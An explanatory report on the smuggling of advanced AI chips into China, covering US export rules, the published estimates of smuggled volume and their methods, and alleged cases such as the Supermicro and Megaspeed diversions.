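# AI chip smuggling into China: what is not known about its scale, routes and actors, and what that does to enforcement

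## What is AI chip smuggling, and what is not known about it?

AI chip smuggling means moving advanced US-designed processors into China in breach of US export rules. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most powerful AI chips there and has refused applications by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a study by C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit trade. Chips still reach China. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for exporters from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes one of the larger cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an action against a network that had allegedly exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong.

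It is unclear how much of the trade such cases represent. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They argue that such wide uncertainty itself hinders enforcement.

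An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Both jobs consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market, and its A100, H100 and newer Blackwell chips appear in most reported smuggling cases. AMD sells competing chips such as the MI325X.

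Grunewald and Fist write that Chinese developers want these chips because they are faster and more plentiful than Chinese ones and have more mature software. They cite Epoch AI data showing that only two of 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. That count is becoming outdated. By August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) was describing a Chinese market dominated by domestic chips. But China's demand for computing power is still growing, and it still cannot legally obtain the most powerful US chips.

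### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes export controls, decides on licences and enforces the rules. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), and its rules make up the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but the Justice Department handles criminal cases. BIS keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence.

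Controlled products have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers AI chips above certain levels of performance. ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so a chip is still controlled once it is installed in a server. BIS mainly measures performance by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The top tier of 3A090 starts at a TPP of 4,800. An A100 is just above that, at about 5,000, and an H100 is at about 15,800.

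Chips differ so much that counting them is not very informative. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead, meaning the number of H100s that would supply it. By TPP alone, Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, is worth about 0.15 of an H100. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, which matters a good deal for running a finished model rather than training one, so no single conversion rate suits both purposes.

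In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls on AI chips, which covered the A100. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips that kept them under the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the thresholds and covered those chips too.

Since 17 November 2023, the 2023 rule has also required exporters to get a licence to send AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the company's data centre is in Singapore or Dubai. In 2026 exporters were still asking whether this applied, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

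Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall below the 2023 thresholds. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

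A larger loosening came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy some more powerful chips. BIS put this into a rule on 13 January 2026. For chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) or AMD's MI325X, the rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaces a "presumption of denial" with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must stay under a performance ceiling and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to Morrison Foerster, the conditions include customer screening, independent testing in the United States and a showing that the sale will not leave US buyers short. On 14 January the president put a 25 per cent tariff on the same chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan and which enter the United States before going on to China.

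### Renting chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can also use an AI chip without possessing it, by renting time on one in a Malaysian data centre, for example. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that US export regulations (EAR) did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So for years a Chinese firm needed a licence to buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one.

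BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. Anyone who ships AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (BIS's Country Group D:5). The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.

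"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train large models. Linked data centres count as one. The duty also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers later, and operators that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shops and social media.

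The same rule makes three further changes:

- Five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence for AI chips. Companies with a US headquarters or US parent are exempt there, provided that the exporter files reports.
- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer is not a controlled AI chip.
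- BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

Renting is still not smuggling, because no chip enters China, but a data centre that serves a Chinese customer above the threshold without a licence breaks the export rules. The legal status of earlier deployments of this kind is not quite settled. Morrison Foerster note that BIS included "significant but contestable assertions" about it in the rule.

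### What may go to China now

The November rule's four changes leave the January policy on direct sales in place. Exporters can still sell H200-class chips to customers in China with a licence, and BIS reviews those applications case by case. BIS presumes it will refuse licences for anything more powerful, including Blackwell chips. It also presumes refusal for H200s going to a Chinese company's operations in most other countries, so Alibaba, for example, has a better chance of getting a licence for Hangzhou than for Singapore.

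Few of the AI chips that the US has approved for sale to China appear to have been shipped. BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). All four Chinese companies that the House committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms (Reuters, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026).

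Much of the holdup was on the Chinese side. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on US technology and restricts H200 imports. James reported that the first deliveries arrived only in August, under Chinese import licences, and that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried her remarks, added that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so even the licensed trade is difficult to count from outside. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion is $4,000 each, a fraction of an H200's price, so either Nvidia had not yet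 booked most of that stock as sales or one of the numbers is wrong.

### How a chip reaches its user

Nvidia designs its chips and contracts out their manufacture, mainly to TSMC. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and the November changes, the factory and the firms that package and test the chips must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless the designer is approved or authorised or they can rebut the presumption in one of a few set ways. At this first stage of the supply chain, the concern is more that a Chinese designer will have its own chips made abroad than that chips will be smuggled.

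The designer determines a chip's export control classification number (ECCN) and sells the chip, often to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which builds several chips into one machine. Servers are then sold directly to large cloud companies or to distributors. The distributors supply smaller resellers, who sell to their own customers. A chip may be sold several times before anyone uses it.

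Anyone who sends a chip or server out of the United States must establish what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it and for what. The answers determine whether the sale needs a licence. The same duties apply when someone reexports the chip from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country, so a distributor in Singapore who sells to a buyer in Shenzhen is bound by the same rules as an exporter in California. How much a seller must know before a sale that breaks these rules becomes an offence is a separate and difficult question.

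Sellers are supposed to watch for the warning signs that BIS set out in guidance in May 2025. Morrison Foerster lists several, including a customer with no history in the business, a freight company named as the final user, and payment from a firm that appears nowhere in the shipping papers. Banks that handle the payments and forwarders that handle the shipments can also face enforcement if they ignore warning signs they see. Morrison Foerster advises anyone supplying a data centre to check that the site has enough power, cooling and floor space for the chips ordered.

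The user is at the end of the chain, and may be a cloud company, a laboratory or a university. The November rule now requires cloud companies to look into their own customers, including whether a customer with a foreign name has a Chinese owner. BIS officials can also make an end-use check, a visit to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork.

Diversion occurs when a chip leaves this chain and goes to a destination or user other than the one declared. It becomes smuggling if the chip enters China without the required licence. An unlicensed delivery to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia is diversion but not smuggling, because the chip does not enter China.

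### The CNAS claim

Grunewald and Fist argue that neither BIS nor the chip firms have a clear picture of how many smuggled chips get through, which places they pass through and end up in, or who the key actors are. As a result, they argue, officials cannot block diversion in advance, punish smugglers reliably, or properly evaluate whether the controls work.

The paper also uses a narrower term, "detailed data", for facts about a suspected case that would lead directly to enforcement action. Its examples are the exporter's business identity, the legal identities of the people involved in the transaction, and the serial numbers of the smuggled devices.

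Estimating the scale of smuggling takes different knowledge from tracing particular shipments. A statistician might get the yearly total about right without being able to identify a single shipment, and a prosecutor with invoices, names and serial numbers can bring a case without knowing what share of the trade it represents. Punishing someone takes detailed data, evaluating the controls takes totals, and blocking a shipment takes facts about a particular sale early enough to act on them.

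The claim dates from June 2025, before the November 2026 rule and before Congress raised BIS's budget for 2026 by 23 per cent. Grunewald and Fist thought that large-scale smuggling could easily happen without leaving detailed data behind, so they did not take the shortage of such data as a sign that there was little smuggling. They used more scattered evidence, mainly press investigations and the listings of Chinese online sellers, to estimate its scale.

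## How many chips have been smuggled into China?

Three groups have published estimates of how much AI computing power smugglers have moved into China. Grunewald and Fist made the first, a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. In spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, followed in April with *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gave a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025.

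All three come with a 90 per cent interval, meaning a range that the authors think has a nine in ten chance of containing the true figure. The intervals are very wide. This table gives the medians in H100e, with the intervals in brackets:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from the row above | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
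| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Grunewald and Fist estimated the number of chips, and Epoch AI converted their results into the H100e figures in their row. Epoch AI gives their model's interval as 17,000 to 772,000 chips. All the figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and none of the three estimates covers 2026.

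In 2023, Grunewald and Fist forecast a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled into China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate for 2024 is about 11 times that. *AI Chip Smuggling Into China*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald was a researcher, described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent", with larger quantities possible later.

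Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after October 2023, when BIS blocked exports of the A800 and H800. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before then, but industry sources had told him that large H100 operations were running by early 2024. In mid-2024 reporters at The Information, a technology news site, interviewed people from eight separate smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One order they reported was for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip including the servers. At that price, the eight networks would have moved at least 16,000 chips in total, if none of their deals overlapped.

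### The CNAS model

Grunewald and Fist's estimate is mostly a count of sellers multiplied by a guess at how much each one sells. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors in China openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, and its reporters were in direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist's own search of Chinese websites found a similar number. Some of these sellers might have had no chips or run several shopfronts, and other sellers, especially big ones, might not have advertised. So Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number could be half or double, and used a 90 per cent interval of 38 to 150.

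For sales, they used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month for the average seller. The extremes of the two ranges are very far apart:

- 38 sellers × 17 chips × 12 months = about 7,750 chips a year
- 150 sellers × 1,000 chips × 12 months = 1.8 million chips a year

Both extremes are unlikely to occur at once. Grunewald and Fist ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and multiplies them to produce a spread of results. A hand calculation can roughly reproduce the median. If half the middle value is as likely as double it, the middle of each range is its geometric mean, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips a year per seller. Multiplying these gives about 118,000 chips, not far below the published median.

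The result depends heavily on the range for sales per seller, which rests on thin evidence. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected imply an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, seventy sellers would have sold 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. Grunewald and Fist also considered higher averages because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. That seems reasonable, since those three orders total 9,200 chips and journalists are unlikely to have found most of the year's trade. But, as they point out, reporters are also more likely to hear about big orders than small ones, and the data don't show where the average lies between 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

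Their second pathway is a cloud company that acts as a front. It buys chips directly from a server maker or chip firm, keeps some in a real data centre and sends the rest to China. They assumed that South and Southeast Asia have between one and ten such fronts, and that each buys 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverts 40 to 99 per cent of them. They capped the purchases at 100,000 because larger orders would attract press coverage. At the extremes, these assumptions give 4,000 and 990,000 smuggled chips a year.

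Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024 and a 20 per cent chance that both pathways did. They kept the last 5 per cent for the possibility that the whole framework was wrong, which they modelled as noise. The 20 per cent now looks low, because the largest alleged cases since then have involved cloud companies or single large buyers. However, much of the alleged traffic in those cases dates from 2025.

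The paper also counts online listings as a separate check. It finds 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese sites (Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao), 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how many chips they had in stock, which averaged about 1,200 for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives 98,400 chips, which the paper rounds to 100,000.

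Grunewald and Fist call this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, while big buyers would negotiate directly with suppliers and never appear on a shopping site. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists. The similarity between the 100,000 and 140,000 figures doesn't confirm either one, because one is stock on a particular date and the other is sales over a year.

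Prices are perhaps better evidence that the trade was large. The reports that Grunewald and Fist gathered suggest smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. If only a small number had been getting through, buyers with few alternatives would presumably have bid the price up.

Grunewald and Fist modelled how large-scale smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, so they expect their numbers to understate how difficult such smuggling is.

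### Adding 2025

Zakaria used the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged and ran a similar simulation for 2025. He expected more smuggling in 2025 for two reasons. Nvidia was shipping its Blackwell chips in quantity, and one of them, the B200, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. The US government had also restricted the H20 in April, which left Chinese companies short of chips for running models.

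Zakaria counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100. According to Epoch AI, though, only about 67 per cent of the chips in the CNAS model were H100s or H200s, and the rest were older A100s, each worth about a third of an H100. Using Epoch AI's conversion for 2024 would lower Zakaria's total from 452,000 H100e to about 415,000, which is a small change compared with the width of the interval.

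His simulation had a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025 before US prosecutors announced charges over diverted Supermicro servers in March 2026. He then raised the lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000. ChinaTalk presents this as a sign of how wildly each new data point can change the result.

### Counting diverted chips

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China and combined them. One starts from chips that went missing on their way to legitimate users (diversion), and the other from chips on sale in China (resale). Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two estimates should agree if both methods are accurate.

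To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists gave a number of chips, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. They range from six A100s in a case involving a college student to about 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case. Most are allegations that no court has ruled on. One exception is the case of the company Hao Global, where a plea deal supports the belief that 1,776 H100s reached China.

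The calculation from there is simple in outline:

T = R × a / d

R is the reported total, and a is the share of R that was real and arrived in China. The detection rate, d, is the share of all smuggled computing power that has come to light, and T is the total smuggled. Suppose a is 0.5, meaning half of the reported 282,000 H100e arrived. T is then 1.41 million if a tenth of all smuggling has come to light, 564,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, and 176,000 at 80 per cent. The last figure is below the reported total because half of that total is assumed to be wrong or to have ended up elsewhere.

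Epoch AI's own assumptions imply a value close to 0.5. In the Supermicro case, it assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion in servers went to China. For Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose chips Nvidia could not all find, it assumed that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did. It then scaled its estimates down to allow for inaccurate reporting, to a median of 80 per cent of their original size. Taking the middle of each range gives a value for a of about 0.54.

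The Supermicro range depends heavily on judgement. Prosecutors value the servers sold to a front company at $2.5 billion, but the shipments they specifically allege reached China, in April and May 2025, were worth only $510 million. They also allege that "most" of the servers the front company ordered went to China, which Epoch AI used to set its lower limit at half. Counting only the $510 million would cut the estimate for this case from 141,000 H100e to about 29,000.

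### Where the detection rate comes from

The detection rate matters most on the diversion side, and Epoch AI had no direct evidence for it. It used a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It considered these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also involves financial deception. It also argued that detection is easier than interception, because customs officers who miss ten shipments may still learn of them all from the company's records if they catch the eleventh.

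That last argument is good, but the borrowed figures are weak. Tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns and compare the evasion they find with what ordinary enforcement catches. Nobody has published a comparable audit of exported AI chips. Tax evaders also file returns with the authority looking for them, whereas a front company in Southeast Asia may have no contact with US officials.

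Epoch AI also gives two different 90 per cent intervals for the detection rate, 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The difference affects only the low end of the total, because the high end depends on the 10 per cent figure, which is the same in both. With the same values for R and a as before, a detection rate of 80 per cent gives 176,000 H100e, and 60 per cent gives 235,000.

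A fixed detection rate is also hard to use when a few cases are so large. Without Supermicro, R would be about 141,000 H100e, and with a at 0.5 and d at 25 per cent the total would be 282,000. Adding the case doubles the total to 564,000, although the indictment did not change the number of chips in China. If the second total is right, the detection rate before March 2026 was half what someone using this method would have assumed, and the same could be true today if another case of that size is still hidden. But big schemes may be easier to detect than small ones, since they need big orders, big warehouses and many people. In that case there may be no more cases of that size to find, and dividing by 25 per cent overstates the total.

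The public also learns about smuggling cases later than the government does. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors announced charges long after BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company. Officials may now be working on other cases that would raise R when they become public.

Taken together, Epoch AI's assumptions give a diversion estimate with a median of about 530,000 H100e and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

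### Counting chips on sale in China

The resale estimate builds on the CNAS model. Epoch AI kept CNAS's range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 but widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, because journalists had reported less on the number of sellers that year. It also kept the range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year for most of the period. For April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20, it raised the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000 chips per seller. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in those months, about $400 million of it through a single seller.

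Epoch AI also changed the simulation so that sales vary from seller to seller, but all sellers share the ups and downs of the market. Applying one randomly drawn average sales figure to all 75 or so sellers would make the interval far too wide, because a high draw would make them all large at once. If each seller had a separate draw, the high and low figures would largely cancel out, leaving the interval far too narrow.

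Some chips bypass the resale market because the companies that will use them arrange the import themselves. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so sellers can advertise and journalists can find them, but private arrangements are harder to detect. Epoch AI assumed that 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through sellers, with an interval of 57 to 96 per cent, and scaled up its total to match, which adds about a fifth at the median. The resulting resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

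Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates draw by draw, giving more weight to diversion because it has more cases with specific quantities. The published median is 660,000, which is higher than 615,000, the plain average of the two medians (530,000 and 700,000). The extra weight on diversion should pull the result below 615,000, but both distributions have long right tails, and a very high draw from either one pulls up the average. Averaging also narrows the interval. Epoch AI explains both effects in its report.

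Narrowing the interval makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but the estimates share some evidence, since five cases appear on both the diversion list and the resale list. Epoch AI could instead have treated the two as alternative models and drawn at random from one or the other. The median would then have been between 530,000 and 700,000, and the top of the interval above 1.6 million.

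The three groups' agreement is also less reassuring because their estimates share sources. Epoch AI took its seller model from CNAS, and Zakaria took his whole 2024 figure from there, so all three depend to some extent on one newspaper's count of about 70 distributors in July 2024. Zakaria also changed his estimate because of the Supermicro charges, which account for half of Epoch AI's reported total. The groups' chip counts are close. For 2024, CNAS estimated about 136,000 chips and Epoch AI about 169,000. For 2025, Zakaria estimated about 216,000 and Epoch AI about 280,000. The estimates differ more in H100e because Epoch AI assumed newer chips, with Blackwells making up about half of its 2025 total.

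### Two cases make up most of the total

Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100e of Epoch AI's reported total of 282,000, and Megaspeed for about 111,000. Together they make up 89 per cent of it. If either number is wrong, or if some chips are counted in both, the diversion estimate changes a great deal.

Epoch AI treated the Megaspeed case and the March charges as separate. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced the charges, which concerned servers that allegedly went through an unnamed front company. Epoch AI concluded that this company was probably not Megaspeed, partly because Megaspeed reportedly bought directly from Nvidia and from a different server maker, Aivres. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that the recipient was a Bangkok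 firm called OBON.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked the two cases. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the owner of a Chinese electronics company worked with two of the original defendants to send servers to China for "Megaspeed and its customers", among others. *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Gulf News, adds that the defendants allegedly used a pass-through company to hide who the real customers were. One defendant, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and the other two are fugitives.

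This does not prove that Epoch AI counted the same chips twice, because Megaspeed may have bought one set in its own name, some of which Nvidia later failed to find, and received another set through the pass-through company. The Justice Department's announcement does not give the size of any overlap, which could range from zero to most of Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e.

If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro figure, R would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. With a held at 0.5, the total would drop from 1.41 million to 855,000 at a detection rate of 10 per cent, from 564,000 to 342,000 at 25 per cent, and from 176,000 to 107,000 at 80 per cent. If only half of the missing chips were in the Supermicro figure, the total at 25 per cent would be about 453,000.

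The actual effect on Epoch AI's model would be smaller, because Epoch had already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. With the middle of each of its ranges and a detection rate of 25 per cent, removing Megaspeed cuts the diversion total from about 612,000 to 434,000 H100e, or by 29 per cent instead of 39. The blended figure would fall by even less, because the resale estimate does not use the Megaspeed number.

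Megaspeed's entry might be wrong even without any overlap. Epoch AI's 50,000 missing chips are the difference between the 136,000 that Megaspeed had reportedly imported by November 2025 and the 86,000 or so that Nvidia found in an audit. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, without saying how many it found there. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

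Other reporting suggests the opposite. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion worth of shipments through Chinese companies. The report is based on two people who know her. The shipments reportedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, which would be more than half of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole country through 2025. It is unclear how many of these chips were among those Megaspeed bought. The December indictment does not accuse her of wrongdoing.

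### Evidence from trade records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't rely on sellers or indictments. When goods move from Malaysia to China, both countries should record them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. A smuggler has good reason to hide the destination when the goods leave Malaysia but less reason to lie when they arrive, since China does not enforce US export rules.

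The missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 128,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, the price implied by two of the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list. It would buy about 180,000 at the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, which reflects newer chips. Either figure is large for one route and fits better with the middle of the published intervals than with the bottom.

The gap may not be smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently. For example, when goods pass through a third place such as Hong Kong, the exporter may list that place as the destination while the importer lists the country where the goods were made. The method also misses any chips that smugglers declared as something else on arrival.

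C4ADS (2026) counted only chips that appeared explicitly in trade data and six months of government records. It says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. The count is useful as a lower bound, but it cannot bring down the upper end of the estimates.

### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has disputed that the trade is large. Grunewald writes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. The company has also argued that it has nothing to gain from an illicit trade, which it called a burden on its business. More recently, after reports of banned B300 chips in the network of a state-owned telecoms company, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

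The claim that there is no evidence of smuggling is now hard to defend, because people involved have admitted to it, and their admissions do not depend on a simulation. Lawfare carried an interview with Steve Burke, editor of the hardware channel Gamers Nexus, who traced the whole chain from supplier to buyer for a documentary and found people in China willing to talk about it on the record. In addition to the Hao Global plea, a broker in the Supermicro case pleaded guilty in October 2026, Gulf News reports.

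In December 2026 Huang took a more limited position, telling US lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips and promising to "get to the bottom" of it. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he also said under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". This explains why some diversion happens, so it is hard to reconcile with the earlier denials. It also means that we can infer little about volume from Nvidia's failure to find evidence, because a company that cannot see its customers' customers would not expect to find much.

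Smuggled chips could be "a drop in the bucket" for Nvidia and still make up a large share of China's computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3 per cent of the computing power in all the world's AI chips, but roughly a third of China's. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 H100e, is more than the roughly 220,000 that China got from all the H20s it bought legally before the April 2025 restriction.

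The low end of the CNAS interval for 2024, about 17,000 chips, is now hard to believe as a total for the trade through 2025. The Financial Times' reporting alone implies about 24,000 chips in three months of 2025, by Epoch AI's conversion. A total in the hundreds of thousands of H100e seems likely, but the evidence does not show whether it is 300,000 or well over a million.

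## Who moves the chips, and through which countries?

To smuggle a chip into China, someone has to order it, pay for it, get the order past the server maker's checks and ship it. In public cases, different people usually do these jobs, often in different countries. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas divides the process into four stages: buying the chips, getting past customs controls, leaving port, and transshipment (passing goods through a third country). Harithas lists 11 tactics that smugglers might use but calls the specifics of the trade "opaque". Court cases have revealed a good deal about how the chips are bought, but less about the other stages.

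### The roles

| Role | What they do | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| End buyer | Uses the chips in China | Purchase records of universities and institutes; little on private companies |
| Broker | Connects Chinese customers with suppliers and front companies | A guilty plea in the Supermicro case |
| Front company | Orders chips in its own name to hide the real buyer | Press interviews; untried charges in the US and Singapore |
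| Insider at a server maker | Gets suspicious orders approved | Untried charges against two Supermicro employees |
| Cloud company | Buys chips for a data centre and may send some to China | Megaspeed's missing chips, which the company disputes |
| Freight forwarder | Packs and ships the goods | Brief mentions in US charges |
| Reseller in China | Sells chips to local customers | Open advertising and published contracts |

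Guilty pleas are the firmest evidence about any of these roles, but there are few. Besides the broker, a Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology out of the United States, according to the Justice Department's announcement about Operation Gatekeeper.

US prosecutors can most easily learn about people who deal with US companies, so their charges describe brokers and insiders in detail but mostly call the buyers in China just "customers". Resellers advertise, which makes them easier to find.

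Freight forwarders are probably the least understood actors. In the Supermicro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes, but the Justice Department did not say in its March announcement whether the company knew what it was handling or where the goods were supposed to go.

The roles also overlap. The broker in the Supermicro case was a Supermicro contractor as well, and a Chinese businessman charged in December allegedly financed purchases, ordered servers through his own companies and arranged the shipping.

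### The $120 million order through Malaysia

The order for 2,400 H100s that The Information reported in 2024 went through a front company in Malaysia. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so this would have been about 300 servers.

An order of that size from Malaysia would not look odd by itself, because companies have been building large data centres there. But 300 such servers can draw about 3 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. A seller who followed Morrison Foerster's advice and checked the site's power supply could therefore spot a site without enough power to run them, which a check of only the company's name and address would miss.

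The evidence for the order comes from the smugglers and is stronger than a rumour, but no court has tested it. The case has the simplest structure on record, with one front company between a supplier and a Chinese customer. The Supermicro case is more complicated because prosecutors allege that people at the company helped run the front.

### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men. Supermicro (2026) confirmed the same day that all three were associated with it and that it was not a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

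According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. This differs from the usual view of front companies, which is that they deceive the seller. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1 and, after repacking, to China. Brokers dealt with the customers in China, and the group used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order and where in the country to send them.

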